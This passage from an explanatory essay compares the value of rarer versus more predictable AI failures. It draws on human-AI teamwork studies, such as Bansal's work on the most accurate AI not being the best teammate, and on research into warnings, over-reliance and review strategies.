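These scores give a more realistic idea of what predictability is worth. With the game's payoffs, a 20% error rate and the equal-width bell curves from the earlier examples, a user who made the best use of a signal scoring 0.84 would still miss about 24% of errors and needlessly override 24% of correct outputs. The break-even rate would be about 12%, not 4%. It would be about 8% for a signal scoring 0.945 and 19% for one scoring 0.55. Reducing random errors from 20% to 10% would therefore help more than adding a signal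 that scored 0.84.

### When the most accurate AI is not the best teammate

Developers usually train a system to be right as often as possible, regardless of which cases it gets wrong. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can make the person and system perform worse as a team.

In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses *β*. Solving the task costs *λ* in effort, and the person gets it right with probability *a*, which is the same for every task. The person also takes the AI's stated confidence, *p*, at face value and chooses whichever option has the higher expected payoff. They therefore accept when:

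*p* − (1 − *p*)*β* ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)*β* − *λ*

This simplifies to *p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*). In the main tests, *β* was 1, *λ* was 0.5 and the person was always right (*a* was 1), so they accepted answers whose confidence was at least 75%. They solved the rest themselves, for a payoff of 0.5 each.

Under these rules, the AI's accuracy matters only on the answers that the person accepts. For example, an AI might be confident and right on 60 of 100 cases, and unsure about the other 40 but right on 28 of them. It is 88% accurate, and the pair earn 80 points, with one point for each of the 60 answers the person accepts and half a point for each of the 40 cases the person handles. A second AI might be confident and right on 70 cases, and unsure about the other 30 but right on only 15 of them. It is 85% accurate, but the pair earn 85 points because the person handles only 30 cases.

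Bansal and colleagues then trained systems to maximise the pair's expected payoff. They tested the systems on data about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, and on artificial data they built to illustrate the problem. The table compares their simpler type of model before and after this change in training.

| Data | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 73% → 48% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
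| German loans | 75% → 74% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 67% → 50% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Artificial example | 86% → 69% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

The expected payoff depends on how much confidence the AI places in the right answer, while the actual payoff depends only on whether the final decision is right and who made it. If the AI gives a correct answer with 80% confidence, the expected payoff is 0.6. Raising its confidence to 99% raises the expected payoff to 0.98, but the person would accept the answer at either confidence level, so the actual payoff stays at 1.

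Retraining lowered the actual payoff on all four sets of real data. On the credit-risk data, the retrained AI's confidence was always low, so the person decided every case alone, for a payoff of 0.5. This slightly raised the expected payoff but lowered the actual payoff, because the more accurate AI had been helping.

Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for the best simple models that used two pieces of information about each case. Searching for the highest actual payoff produced a gain of 0.068 on the artificial example, but no more than 0.007 on any real data set, with slight losses on two. The artificial example proves that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, but the real data give little reason to expect a large practical benefit from this method.

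The gains in expected payoff were usually larger when the person was less skilled. On the credit-risk data, the gain was 0.133 when the person was right 80% of the time and 0.013 when they were always right. Larger penalties for wrong decisions usually reduced the gain, because the person then accepted fewer answers. As the penalty rose from 1 to 5, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero on the hospital data, but it grew on the German loan data.

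Everyone in this study was simulated, though some evidence suggests that real people can use an AI's confidence. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes experiments in which people working with an AI did better than the people or the AI alone on three sets of tasks, and explanations added no significant benefit beyond a confidence score. But the confidence of the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests barely distinguished its successes from its failures, so a user who trusted it would do much worse than the model predicts.

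People can also choose the wrong tasks for a more capable system. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a model can answer every question another model gets right, and more, yet have a lower success rate on the questions people give it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first model learn to ask it only about arithmetic, but users of the second assume it can do all mathematics, including single-variable calculus.

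With 100 questions of each type and the game's payoffs, the first model's users would earn 400 cents from arithmetic. The second model's users would earn 800 cents from 200 correct answers and lose 1,600 from 100 wrong ones, a net loss of 800 cents. The proof shows that such a reversal is possible for some pattern of use, but not that it is common.

Vafa and colleagues also collected 18,972 examples of how people's expectations changed after they saw a model answer one question, and used these examples to simulate which other questions people would trust it with. When users needed to be more than 50% confident, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they needed 99% confidence, it scored lowest, but all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. All eight models are now old, and the people in the simulation had seen only one answer.

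### Experiments that varied both

Few experiments have varied both how often a system fails and how predictable its failures are. In the missile game by Daronnat and colleagues, people did better with the reliable but unpredictable agent than with the unreliable but predictable one. So cutting the agent's errors by a little more than half, from about 70% to 30%, helped more than making them predictable. With the assembly-line payoffs, the break-even formula would have required a much larger cut. But in the missile game, people who knew which way the aim was off still had to correct it while more missiles fell.

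The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues varied the number of errors and whether they fell on easy or hard tasks. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to make the tool seem less predictable and so discourage cautious people from using it. But both patterns were easy to see, so the experiment did not compare predictable errors with unpredictable ones.

Neither experiment included an imperfect system with an error rate near 1%, and no other experiment appears to have varied both the predictability and the frequency of errors at such rates, possibly because of the time it would take. To compare 2% predictable errors with 0.4% unpredictable ones, each participant would need to do about 1,000 tasks with each system to see an average of 20 predictable errors and four unpredictable ones. At 20 seconds per task, that would take about five and a half hours per system.

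### The case for rarer failures

**Many agents run unsupervised.** If nobody is there to override an agent, every predictable error gets through. In the formula, *m* is 1 and *n* is 0, so the break-even rate equals *e*. Any reduction in errors is then worth more than making them predictable.

People who know how an agent tends to fail can plan around those failures before it starts. A company that knows its agent misreads scanned invoices can send those invoices to a person and let the agent handle the rest overnight. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that, with a fixed computing budget, deciding which tasks deserved more computation worked better than stopping runs that seemed to be failing. An agent that could recognise risky tasks might also decline them without a supervisor. These approaches don't help with failures that depend on what happens during the run, and early monitors could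 barely predict those failures.

Some users never learn the pattern, so they benefit from rarer failures but not from predictable ones. If only half of users learn to recognise the errors, the break-even rate in the original example rises from 4% to 12%.

Learning the pattern can also be expensive. Someone who, like the player described earlier, accepts five wrong answers before learning it loses 80 cents. Once they know it, a system with 20% predictable errors earns them 0.4 cents more per task than one with 6% unpredictable errors. They would need 200 tasks to recover that loss, and an update could change the pattern before then.

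Developers can shorten this period by telling users where the system fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who received such descriptions overrode more of the AI's systematic errors and relied on it more elsewhere. Their accuracy improved, although in one task they still did worse than the AI alone.

Even users who have this information may not act on it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI's accuracy dropped from 100% to 60%. Giving people information about the conditions helped them understand the AI's limits, but they still agreed with its wrong advice too often. Such information may therefore reduce the share of errors that users miss, but not to near zero.

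**Attackers can exploit predictable weaknesses.** If an agent always misreads a certain kind of scanned invoice, a fraudster can send only that kind. A weakness that affects 1% of ordinary invoices would then affect all of the fraudulent ones.

Random failures don't reliably protect an agent from attackers, who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of making the agent fail, 1,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers may also find a pattern that ordinary users haven't noticed. But a company that knows about a weakness can block the affected documents or have a person read them. Predictable failures are therefore most dangerous when attackers know the pattern and the company either doesn't know it or hasn't acted on it.

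**The same failure can affect many users at once.** If 1,000 people give an agent the same task and it fails at random 1% of the time, about ten of them will get a bad result. If it always fails the same 1% of tasks, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of failures is the same, but a thousand simultaneous failures could overwhelm a bank or hospital that could have handled ten.

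This risk arises because the agent fails the same way from run to run, which does not necessarily make its failures predictable to users. If people recognise the task as risky, they can avoid giving it to the agent. Shared failures are also easier to discover. If each affected user has a 10% chance of noticing, there is a 35% chance that ten failures will all go unnoticed, but almost no chance that a thousand will. Once someone notices, the developer can fix the problem for everyone, although too late for users who have already suffered irreversible losses.

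**People who know where an agent usually fails may treat everything else as safe and check it less.** Bowden's participants caught fewer failures at points where they expected the automation to be reliable. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), programmers often dealt with errors that an AI tool had highlighted but submitted code with important parts missing, since the tool could only highlight existing code.

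People can also rely too much on medical aids that mark suspicious areas. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked people without medical training to look for rare cancers in breast X-rays with an aid that displayed a written message instead of marking the image. People still relied on it too much. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and the aid displayed it only to warn of a possible cancer, not to declare other images clear.

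Warning people about some of an AI's mistakes does not always make them less careful about the rest. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI partner had picked the right puzzle piece. When the experimenters used the correct answers to add expressions of doubt to about half of the AI's wrong moves, people accepted 34% of those moves, down from 59%. They also accepted 37% of the wrong moves without a warning, down from 51%.

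Warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty worked less well. Only 69% of them marked real errors, and people accepted 62% of the errors that the warnings missed, up from 56%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI was right on 36% of moves in this experiment, so people had more reason to stay suspicious than users of a more accurate agent would.

More detailed warnings do not necessarily solve the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertainty for each stated relationship made them less likely to check other sources, perhaps because they treated the markings as verification.

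One remedy is to have people look for errors before they see the warnings. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people who searched each X-ray before seeing the aid's marks missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. This takes reviewers more time because they have to examine every case.

Another approach is to keep reviewing some of the cases that the AI does not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for a US food-assistance programme. When reviewers checked only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI found every detectable error, and 17 did if it found fewer. When reviewers also checked unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25, so the result depended less on how many errors the AI found. The simulation could not show whether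 real reviewers would check the unflagged cases carefully.

Focusing on a danger zone can still be worthwhile if it contains most of the failures. If an agent fails on 20 of 1,000 tasks, a user who skims every result and catches half of the failures will find ten. A user who checks only the danger zone, but carefully enough to catch 80% of the failures there, will find more than ten if the zone contains at least 13 of the 20.
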